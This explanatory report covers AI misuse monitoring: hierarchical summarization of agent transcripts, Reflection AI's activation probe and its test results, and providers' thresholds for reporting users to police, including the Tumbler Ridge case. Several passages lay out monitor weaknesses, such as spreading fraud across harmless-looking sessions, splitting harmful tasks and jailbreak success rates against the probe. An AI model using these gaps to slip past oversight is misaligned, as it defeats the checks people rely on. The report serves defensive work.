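Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use an American company's model when they had private ones, and suggested that they might have wanted someone to notice. A group that runs a model on its own computers leaves no usage log with any provider. The victims' network records may be the only evidence unless the police seize the attackers' machines. Published cases therefore come mostly from monitored services and cannot be used to estimate how common misuse of private models is.

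Even in the espionage case, Anthropic could see only the part of the operation that passed through Claude. The attackers' framework tracked each attack and combined the results, and that record was outside Anthropic's systems.

Agents that work on a user's own computer create a similar gap. Claude Code can open files, run commands and use the network on the user's machine. The provider receives the commands the model requests and any output the agent sends back. If the agent writes a program and the user runs it the next day, the transcript may not include the run. Code can also run before the model does anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws, since fixed, that allowed code in a downloaded project to run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Such an attack might leave no trace in the transcript.

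Employers can cover some of this gap with endpoint detection software, which monitors staff computers for suspicious activity. But Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This limits the damage from a mistake or an injected instruction, because the code can reach only the folders the user has shared. It also prevents the employer's security software from inspecting what happens inside the virtual machine, though the software can detect that one is running. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring.

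| Where the agent's code runs | What the provider can record | What the employer's security software can see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | Model traffic and the code's activity | Little beyond the browser |
| Employee's computer | Model traffic, including output sent back to the model | Programs, files and network connections |
| Virtual machine on that computer | Model traffic, including output sent back to the model | A sealed process, with event logs available later |
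| Attacker's own computer, with a private model | Nothing | Only the effects on the employer's systems |

An employer investigating a suspicious agent on a staff computer may need to match its own event logs with the provider's transcript step by step. Under zero data retention, the provider may have no transcript.

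## Methods for reading agent transcripts

A reviewer spending one minute per transcript would need 144 hours to read the 8,640 transcripts in the click-fraud example, and each one would look like an honest test. So other models have to do most of the reading. Anthropic has one model condense each transcript and then look for patterns across an account. Reflection AI, which makes the Beam model, scores every token while the agent is still working. This could stop a theft before the agent finishes it, but it would not reveal a click farm.

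### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic developed its method, hierarchical summarization, for the launch of computer use. It already had classifiers for the harms it expected, such as agents creating social media accounts. But a classifier scores each interaction separately, so 8,640 low scores would not trigger a warning even if the interactions were harmful together. Staff also could not read unflagged traffic to look for unexpected harms, because there was too much of it and much of it was private.

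At the first level, a Claude model reads one prompt and its response and writes a summary of a few hundred tokens. According to Sumers and colleagues, the summary records the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the language. Below is an invented example for one of the website owner's transcripts.

| Part of the summary | Content |
|---|---|
| User's intent | Check that the advertisements on a news website open the right pages |
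| Outcome | Clicked 28 advertisements, two of which opened the wrong page |
| Language | English |
| Possible harm | None apparent |

At the second level, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on what the account does and what harm it might cause. The owner's agent ran every five minutes, so one day produces 288 summaries. At 300 tokens each, that is about 86,000 tokens, which a model can read at once.

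The report for that day might show that the account ran the same test 288 times and clicked 8,064 advertisements, and that every run found the same two wrong links, which nobody corrected. This pattern is good evidence of fraud that no single transcript contains, because an owner who wanted to know about wrong links would have fixed them or stopped requesting the test.

The model assigns each report to one of several tiers of harm, which its instructions define with examples. Staff use the tiers to decide which reports to read. Each report also cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests misuse, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample helps them check whether the citations are typical, since the model could have cited the only three suspicious runs in the account.

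The instructions also tell the model to flag obvious harm that the tiers do not cover. It once flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which nobody had listed. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues had found by February 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. By that August, Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity.

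### How accurate the summaries are

Anthropic's safety staff compared a sample of first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues do not give the sample size. The summaries came from a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models would probably do better.

With a 4% error rate, about 12 of the owner's 288 daily summaries would contain a serious mistake. The other 276 would still show the click farm's pattern. Errors matter more when an account has one harmful session among hundreds of ordinary ones, because the summary of that session could be wrong.

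Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the account reports against reviewers' judgements and call the reports highly reliable, but they did not publish comparable figures. Their procedure was also better suited to finding false alarms than missed misuse, because reviewers read each report first and opened the interactions only if the report looked suspicious. A report that made a fraudulent account seem innocent would probably have gone unchecked.

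Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group outside Anthropic, tested hierarchical summarization in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave agents 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, and had other models monitor the work. Monitors that judged each step caught an average of 77% of the tasks. Hierarchical summarization improved on this by up to 13%, and it helped Claude 4 Sonnet monitors more than those using the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

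This is encouraging but limited evidence. The test included only malicious tasks, so it could not measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Each task was also harmful on its own, and most took no more than ten steps. The main reason to summarise an account is to detect fraud spread across thousands of individually harmless sessions, and none of the tasks tested this.

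### What a summary can lose or invent

The second level can use only the details that the first level kept. If the first summary had read "Tested the links on a website", the report would have described an owner carefully checking a website and missed the fraud. Detecting the fraud requires knowing that the links were advertisements and how many times they were clicked, but a model summarizing a single session that looks harmless could easily leave out both details. The compressed histories that Isak and Dressman tested could lose evidence in a similar way.

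A summary can also include an invented motive. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that summarises each action an agent takes in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. It is meant for finding misbehaviour by models but could also help detect misuse. The summarising model is instructed to leave out details so that the same action in two different projects produces almost the same text. The click farm would then appear as about 242,000 nearly identical lines, which are easy to count. But the second line is a guess, since "For checking where the link leads" and "For inflating advertising revenue" both fit the same click. A reviewer who sees either one thousands of times may take the repetition as proof of that motive.

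In an example from Tian and colleagues, an agent was instructed to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. A monitor given only the agent's commands flagged them as malicious. A monitor also given the task and the agent's reasoning wrongly classified them as a legitimate stress test and let them pass.

Usually the extra context helped. In another task, the agent copied image files into a new folder. The command looked harmless, and the monitor detected the theft only when it was also given the instruction to move the files "stealthily" for unauthorised use. Tian and colleagues credit the agent's reasoning, but their monitors received the user's instruction along with it. Much of the benefit may have come from that instruction, and real criminals seldom describe their work so openly.

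A monitor can quote a transcript instead of summarising it. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor in which one model copies passages from the transcript and another scores them. While flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts, it caught 93% of harmful tasks that a user had split into ordinary-looking requests, about the same as a monitor that read the whole transcript. A quotation can still leave out context, but a program can check it against the transcript, unlike a guess about motive.

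### Finding the harmful step

A reviewer who opens a suspicious transcript still has to find the harm in it, and has to find it in time if the provider wants to intervene. Pramod and colleagues measured this on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, using a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it posts the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm between those messages is useful, but one at message 1 interrupts work that is still harmless, and one at message 71 is too late.

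For tasks that a user had split up, the best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps. When the agent immediately refused a harmful request, most of the monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives, but for a provider that depends on the monitor's purpose. A refused request for ransomware is a good reason to look at the account, though not to stop the agent.

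### Cutting and labelling transcripts

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, an activation probe for hacking and related misuse. Training the probe to find the harmful part of a transcript required labels for individual steps.

A program first proposes places to cut each transcript, based on its paragraphs, sentences and code structure. A language model then reads the whole conversation and chooses which of these cuts to make, keeping text that serves the same operation together and cutting where the intent or behaviour changes.

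To label the resulting chunks, another model answers a series of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy. The questions form a fixed graph, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. For example, a user might ask an agent to overwrite a company's billing records so that nobody can recover them. An invented path through the graph could look like this:

1. Does the request involve destroying data? Yes.
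2. Does the user have permission to destroy it? Unclear.
3. If yes, the verdict is harmless. If no, the verdict is harmful.

When an answer is unclear, the model works through more specific questions or follows both branches. It labels the chunk only if every path leads to the same verdict. Here the verdicts differ, so the chunk would stay unlabelled unless something else in the conversation showed whether permission had been given.

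This rule removed very few of the difficult dual-use steps from the data, although it could have removed most of them. In the test set, it left only 99 of about 117,000 requests and agent steps without a label. The model therefore gave nearly every dual-use step a definite label, and the accuracy of those labels is a bigger concern than the few that are missing.

The training set contained about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, and 22% of the chunks were harmful. Probes trained on chunk labels were far better at locating harm than otherwise identical probes trained on one label per transcript, but slightly worse at deciding whether a transcript contained any harm. A provider that only wants to know which transcripts to open may not need chunk labels.

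### How the probe scores each token

As Beam processes a token, it passes lists of numbers called activations through a series of blocks. The probe copies the 5,120 numbers that enter one of the middle blocks and reduces them to 64. The reduction accounts for about 94% of the probe's roughly 350,000 parameters.

The 64 numbers feed into a minGRU, a simple recurrent network. "Recurrent" means that it carries a memory, here 128 numbers, from one token to the next. For each number in the memory, the update is:

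hₜ = (1 − gₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + gₜ × cₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old value, cₜ is a new value computed from the current token, and gₜ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old value that the new one replaces. Suppose the old value is 0.2 and the word "unrecoverable" gives c = 0.9 and g = 0.5. The stored value rises to 0.55. If the next word, "the", gives c = 0 and g = 0.1, the stored value falls only to about 0.5. The probe can therefore keep a high value through the ordinary words that follow an alarming request, and lower it if the agent refuses.

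A weighted sum turns the memory into a raw score, s, and the logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts that score to a value between 0 and 1. The probe flags a chunk if any token's value crosses the threshold, which is set separately for requests and for the agent's own steps.

### The softmax-weighted loss

Each label covers a whole chunk, but the probe scores single tokens, and most tokens in a harmful chunk are ordinary words. If training asked for a high score on all of them, the probe would learn to be suspicious of "the". The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by concentrating on the tokens that already score highest. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the probe to reduce it. The usual loss for one token, where y is 1 for a harmful chunk and 0 for a harmless one, is:

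ℓ(s, y) = −y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))

The method gives each token in the chunk a weight, α, and uses the weights to average the losses:

αₜ = exp(sₜ / η) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / η)

chunk loss = Σₜ αₜ × ℓ(sₜ, y)

The setting η, for which Reflection AI used 0.1, determines how strongly the highest scores dominate. In this invented three-token chunk, "the" has almost no influence.

| Token | Raw score | Weight | Loss if the chunk is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
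|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −2.0 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| overwrite | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| unrecoverable | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **0.61** | **0.78** |

With a plain average, the loss for the harmful chunk would be 1.12, and most of it would come from "the". With the weights, training raises the scores of the two telling words and leaves "the" alone. If the chunk is harmless, training with the same weights lowers the scores of those two words, which are the most likely to cause a false alarm.

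### How well the probe performed

Reflection AI compared the probe with general-purpose language models that read the text. Each text monitor received the cyber policy and scored every chunk from 0 to 100. The company then set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of the harmless transcripts in a validation set. The results below come from a separate test set of 6,282 transcripts.

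| Monitor | Harmful chunks found | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful transcripts found | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The comparison of 93.1% with 72.7% somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. It still did better when Reflection AI compared the two at equal false positive rates. For whole transcripts, the gap at this setting is only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance, so a provider that reviews logs afterwards would gain little accuracy from the probe. The probe's lead is clearer at a stricter setting that aims to flag only 1% of harmless transcripts, where it found 80% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 found 65%.

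The probe's first alarm fell within the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful transcripts. It came earlier in 10%, later in 28%, and not at all in 6%.

Reflection AI also replayed attacks by an automated tester called Shade, which had tried 15,507 times to make Beam help with forbidden tasks. Shade succeeded 1,282 times, or 8.27%. The probe flagged 1,171 of these successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 while Beam was writing it. It missed the other 87, which were 0.56% of all attempts. For 16 of the 88 kinds of task, the probe missed at least one successful attack, so someone who could keep trying could have succeeded without being flagged. Shade received no feedback about which attempts the probe had flagged, so the 0.56% is an estimate for attackers who do not adapt to the probe.

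When few false alarms were allowed, all three text monitors did better than the probe on single requests that were not part of an agent task.

### What a 5% flag rate means in deployment

The 5% target applies to one validation set, which contains a lot of security work. At the same threshold, the share of harmless transcripts that the probe flagged varied widely by source.

| Source of the harmless transcripts | Share flagged |
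|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions by real users | 0.56% |
| Reflection AI's synthetic attack campaign | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Security conversations from the vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Agent transcripts from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, but the general pattern is plausible. The probe rarely interrupts ordinary programmers, and most of its false alarms probably fall on people who do legitimate security work.

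Suppose a provider handles a million agent sessions, 100 of them are misuse, and the probe flags 94 of those. If the other sessions resemble the ordinary coding sessions, the probe will also raise about 5,600 false alerts, and 1.7% of all alerts will be real. If they resemble the deployment data, it will raise about 69,000 false alerts, and 0.14% will be real. At the stricter setting, if the other sessions resemble the coding sessions, the probe might flag 80 of the misuse sessions and raise about 900 false alerts, so 8% of alerts would be real.

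Staff could not investigate 69,000 alerts, so the 5% setting makes sense only if each alert triggers an automatic response that needs little compute, such as adding a cautionary instruction to the agent's next step or sending the transcript to a text monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) supports the second option. It reports that a probe paired with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute, and that the work informed the misuse probes now running in Google's Gemini.

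### What the data and labels leave untested

Synthetic data is less of a problem here than in many studies because more than half of the training conversations came from real deployment. That data was also necessary. Reflection AI trained one probe only on synthetic attacks and another on a mixture of similar size that included deployment data. The synthetic-only probe scored 0.94 at locating harm in new synthetic transcripts (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but only 0.70 on deployment and vendor transcripts, where the probe trained on the mixture scored 0.84. A provider that buys or generates all its training data should expect its test results to be too optimistic.

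The labels are a more serious weakness. The same workflow labelled the training and test sets, so the 93.1% measures how well the probe agrees with that workflow. If the labelling model consistently mislabels a type of attack as routine administration, the probe will learn the same mistake and the test will count it as correct. The text monitors were not trained on these labels, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage.

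Reflection AI's researchers looked at chunks that the probe had flagged but the workflow had labelled harmless. Many of those from harmful transcripts did seem harmful, which suggests that the workflow mislabelled some chunks and that some of the probe's apparent false positives are correct. The researchers did not correct the labels, so the published scores still count these flags as errors. A set of transcripts labelled by security experts would give a better test.

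The results also cover only one model and one type of misuse. The probe depends on Beam's activations, so another company would have to train its own. Reflection AI would have to retrain the probe to detect misuse for fraud or biological weapons.

### Choosing a method

| | Hierarchical summarization | Activation probe | Text monitor on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | After the session, often hours later | During the reply | After each step, with a delay |
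| Main cost | A language model reads every transcript | Some capacity on the provider's chips | A language model call for every step |
| What a reviewer gets | A written report with citations | A score and its position in the text | A score, with reasons if requested |
| Text it needs to keep | Summaries, plus the originals for checking | None for scoring | The current session |

The harm a method can prevent depends on how quickly it reports misuse. If Anthropic's system reported on the website owner once a day, the first report would come after 8,064 clicks, worth about $1,600 at 20 cents each. That delay would be acceptable for click fraud, because most of the month's loss could still be prevented, but far too long for an agent that can copy a customer database in minutes.

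The probe cannot detect the click farm because it clears its memory at the start of each conversation, so it would give the same low scores 8,640 times. A provider needs both methods to catch both kinds of misuse.

The probe is attractive mainly because it needs little computation. It uses about 700,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Kimi K3 uses roughly 200 billion for each new token it processes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that even simpler probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation.

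Running a probe still takes some hardware. With 64 simultaneous users, Reflection AI measured a 0.6% loss of output when the probe had its own chip. But Beam was already running on four chips, so adding a fifth for the probe lowered output per chip by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the four chips instead, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing is probably better for a provider that is short of chips.

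Summarizing transcripts is also affordable for a single suspicious account. At the 2024 rate estimated earlier for Clio, about 2.5 cents per 100,000 tokens, summarizing 288 transcripts of that length would cost about $7 a day. Doing this for millions of accounts would be expensive, which may be why Anthropic has described using the method for particular risks and not for all its traffic.

The probe's main weakness is that it gives no reason for its score, although it can highlight the words "overwrite" and "unrecoverable". In one synthetic transcript, a user presented the destruction of billing records as routine clean-up after a customer left. The probe flagged the transcript, but Kimi K3 missed it, and nobody can tell why because Kimi K3 had instructions to reply with only a number. A provider can ask a text monitor for reasons, at some extra cost, but those reasons may be as unreliable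 as the motives given in a summary.

A better explanation requires more stored text, which Anthropic also wants for comparing sessions and accounts. Summaries would let a provider delete the originals, but a reviewer could then no longer follow the citations to check a guess about motive. Summaries can also be as private as the conversations they describe, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to both. The probe needs no stored text, so it can work under zero data retention. But if it raises an alarm there, the provider has only a score, and no transcript to help decide whether the user did anything wrong.

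## From an alert to a ban or a police report

Most alerts concern people who have done nothing wrong, so a provider has to check an alert before acting on it. The website owner whose agent clicked 8,064 advertisements in a day would join a queue of suspicious accounts, which software would rank for human review. If it ranked them only by the monitor's score, spam might fill the top of the list because it is easy to recognise. A better ranking also weighs the possible damage, so a 2% chance of a bomb plot comes before a 90% chance of click fraud.

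A reviewer reads the sessions behind the alert. If they look fraudulent, the reviewer can search for linked accounts, and this search may expose the conversations of people no monitor has flagged. Restricting access to a few authorised staff means fewer people can read these conversations, but it doesn't limit how many users' conversations those staff read.

Some responses do much less damage than others if the reviewer is wrong. Anthropic warns users and, in severe cases, terminates their accounts. It also built a way to switch off computer use for accounts that show signs of misuse. In the website owner's case, that would stop the clicking, and an honest owner would lose only one feature.

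Some investigations begin without an alert. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff look for unusual spikes in account activity, compare their own records with outside reports, and follow hacker forums and messaging platforms. They share some of what they learn with the authorities and other companies, which makes it harder for a banned user to continue the same project elsewhere. But sharing can spread mistakes, since a second company might block an innocent customer because of a shared identifier without seeing the conversation.

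### What threat reports count

The public learns about these investigations mainly from the providers' threat reports. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development. It chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they do not represent typical misuse. Google publishes similar case studies about Gemini.

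The published counts are hard to compare because companies count different things. In October 2025, OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts when it accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. A network can be one person with five accounts or a reseller with thousands. Either figure could rise because of more crime, better detection or a larger investigations team.

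A provider may also disrupt an operation only after it has done serious damage. Anthropic's report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Counting this as one disrupted operation doesn't show how much harm the provider prevented.

Nor can a provider list the operations it missed. One way to estimate their number is to compare two independent searches, a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one search finds n₁ operations, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

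N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose a provider finds 40 operations, victims and police separately trace 20 to the same provider, and 10 are on both lists. The provider found half of the 20, so the estimated total is 80 and the provider missed about 40. But providers and police exchange leads, which makes their lists overlap more than independent searches would, so the estimate of missed misuse would be too low.

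The provider could more easily find out how many harmless users have had their conversations read by staff, because it would only have to count them. Without that number, someone reading a report of 100 bans can't tell whether staff carried out 120 reviews or 12,000.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed six people at the local secondary school and herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

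OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). They had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account for a policy violation but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". 1130 NewsRadio quotes the company's threshold for referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

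If "imminent" means within days, the reviewers may have applied this rule correctly, since the attack came eight months later. In that case, the rule was at fault, because a person can be dangerous for months before choosing a date.

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the user described gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police before management decided against it. Lawsuits over the shooting allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this.

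Another drawback of banning a dangerous user without telling anyone is that the provider stops seeing what the person writes. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. O'Leary acknowledged that the company's system for detecting repeat offenders had not caught it. OpenAI gave that account to the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the RCMP, Canada's national police force, confirmed hearing from the company after the attack.

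British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The claim is plausible but hard to prove. The police already knew the attacker from several mental health calls, the last in spring 2025. Within the previous two years, they had also seized guns from the home and returned them to their lawful owner. A relative told the Globe and Mail that the police returned the guns about a month before the shooting.

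A report from OpenAI in June 2025 would have been relevant to the decision to return the guns. But days after the attack, the police did not know where the main weapon used at the school had come from, so keeping the seized guns might not have prevented the attack. US prosecutors have since charged a man with helping to plan it. If the charge is true, some of the planning probably took place outside ChatGPT, where OpenAI's reviewers could not have read it.

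The conversations would help show whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable, but the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give them to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

### Threats that Anthropic reported

Anthropic has been more willing to go to the police, at least about threats against the company. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) cites police records, reviewed by the San Francisco Standard, that list at least nine reports from Anthropic in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's customer support service, and in all five cases Anthropic gave the police identifying information about the user.

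In June, a man in Oklahoma who could not get a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee found that he had a criminal history involving violence and considered the threat credible, though Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said that the company had been right to report him and that he still had his account.

On 29 July, another user told Claude that they would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported the threat to the police the next day, and its analyst said then that he did not find it credible because no attack had occurred.

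In August, a man wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which cites the Standard, he made the claim on a Friday afternoon and the police were called at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Anthropic banned the account, and a spokesperson said the safeguards process had worked as intended. The man said he had been joking. As of 4 September, the police had not arrested or charged him.

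The timing of the last two reports suggests that Anthropic did not treat them as emergencies. One reached the police after the threatened attack was due to happen, and the other took more than three days. In the August case, the employee who spoke to the police said he was not worried for his own safety but wanted a record of the incident. That is reasonable for a company that receives repeated threats, and Brinsa notes that days later, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But wanting a record is a lower bar for reporting a user than imminent danger, and the user's name and address still end up in a police file.

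Anthropic also keeps records of concerning behaviour over time through what it calls a "person-of-interest process", according to The American Prospect, which says the company was already tracking several of the people it reported. Such records can show escalation that a single message would not, but they can also cause a bad joke to count against someone for years.

In the Florida case, Anthropic reported a user's threat against other people. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case from the arrest report. A woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and human reviewers reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later told investigators that she used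 AI like a "diary".

Prosecutors charged her with a felony, and the court scheduled her arraignment for 2 November. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation, so this sequence of events relies on the arrest report. The Florida statute covers written threats of a mass shooting sent in a way that allows another person to view them. The court may therefore have to decide whether a message typed to a chatbot qualifies.

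False alarms among these reports are hard to identify. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes a man in South Korea who threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Anthropic sent his data to the FBI, and the resulting police operation found no dangerous materials. The alert was probably wrong as a prediction of an attack, but it correctly identified a threat, which may have been a crime whether or not he owned a weapon.

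### The published thresholds

OpenAI had already loosened its threshold when O'Leary wrote in February 2026. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under the new rules. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and regular checks of its automated thresholds. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia, in its lawsuit, accuses the company of failing to deliver promised reforms.

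| Rule | When the company may inform the police |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, in June 2025 | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others |
| OpenAI, by February 2026 | Possible risk of imminent violence, even without a stated target, means or time |
| OpenAI, answering government requests | Valid legal process, or an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury |
| Anthropic's privacy policy, from September 2026 | Disclosure reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property |
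| Anthropic, answering government requests | Valid legal process, or an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death |

The third row comes from OpenAI's (2026) policy for officials who request data. The policy does not cover when the company's own reviewers should contact the police without being asked. Google's general policy on government requests similarly allows disclosure to prevent death or serious physical harm.

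Anthropic's privacy policy is the broadest of these rules. It covers property as well as people and does not require the harm to be imminent, so it could cover all the threats described above. But it only permits the company to report a user and does not require it to. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who makes the decision, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that don't meet that standard.

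### A legal duty to report

Child sexual abuse material is the main type of content that US federal law requires providers to report. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. The law does not require providers to search for the material, although many do.

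This duty would be hard to extend to threats. A known abuse image is illegal whatever the user's purpose, and a hash can identify it almost with certainty. Violent words have many innocent uses, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people may discuss violence in fictional, historical, political or personal contexts. Reports of abuse images also go first to a specialist centre whose staff can sort them, whereas after the Florida report deputies went to the user's door.

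If a provider faced a large fine for missing an attack and no penalty for a false report, it would have good reason to report every doubtful case. If the duty to report applied only to threats the provider knew about, as it does with abuse images, some companies might choose to monitor less.

In the United States, federal law generally allows providers to volunteer information in an emergency but does not require them to. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to promptly tell the authorities about any information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Article 18 covers services that store content for users, and it is less clear whether a chatbot counts as one.

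Courts could also create a duty. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims tied to the shooting. California's supreme court created a related duty for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. That duty depends on the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge the risk and usually has an identifiable victim to warn. OpenAI's reviewers were working from written messages, which the company says showed no sign of an imminent plan. But OpenAI had judged the messages serious enough for a ban, which makes it harder to argue that it had no reason for concern.

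### Weighing missed attacks against false alarms

The case for a lower threshold is that a missed attack can kill many people, while an unnecessary police visit is usually just unpleasant. Police also have information that a provider lacks, such as earlier calls to the same address and whether anyone there owns a gun. Even a weak warning might have mattered in Tumbler Ridge when combined with what the RCMP already knew.

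The main difficulty is the low base rate of attackers. Suppose a provider has 300 million users, and 30 of them are planning an attack and discuss it with the chatbot. Monitors flag 30,000 accounts for violent messages, including those of all 30 attackers, and send them to human reviewers. The table gives invented results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Attackers reported | Other users reported | Share of reports about an attacker |
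|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | about 300 | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 27 | about 1,500 | 1.8% |
| Loose | 29 | about 6,000 | 0.5% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the moderate one would catch 12 more attackers but add about 1,200 mistaken reports, or 100 for each additional attacker caught. Most people would probably accept that if the reports led to a calm conversation with police at the door. Moving from moderate to loose would catch only two more attackers, with about 2,250 more mistaken reports for each one. At some point, the extra reports would also take up police time needed for real cases.

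The harm from a mistaken report depends largely on how the police respond. Armed officers who expect a gunman could hurt a frightened or confused person, and someone in a mental health crisis may be less able to follow their instructions. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a criticism of the company by the law firm Edelson. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 17 when OpenAI banned her account. The concern is legitimate, but it is a better reason to make the visit more careful, perhaps by including a mental health worker, than to not report at all.

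Frequent reports could also lead people to stop confiding in chatbots. If ten of the 30 attackers kept quiet for fear of the police, the moderate threshold would catch 18 instead of 27. Many more people who have violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them would lose a place to talk, and the chatbot could no longer direct them to help. The Florida woman's description of Claude as a diary suggests that some users write without imagining a human reader, but it doesn't show how many would stop if they knew a person might read their messages.

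CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes an earlier OpenAI policy under which human reviewers examined threats to others and could refer extreme cases to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because some people threaten themselves and others in the same conversation. The two can also be confused, as in the July bomb threat, when Claude offered a suicide helpline to a user who insisted they were not in crisis.

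### Notice and appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic both let banned users appeal, but a reviewer's mistake is harder to correct if the user does not know which conversation caused the ban. The honest website owner could do little if told only that they had broken the policy on fraud. If told that their agent had clicked 8,064 advertisements on 3 May, they could explain the test, or at least realise that it had been running every five minutes.

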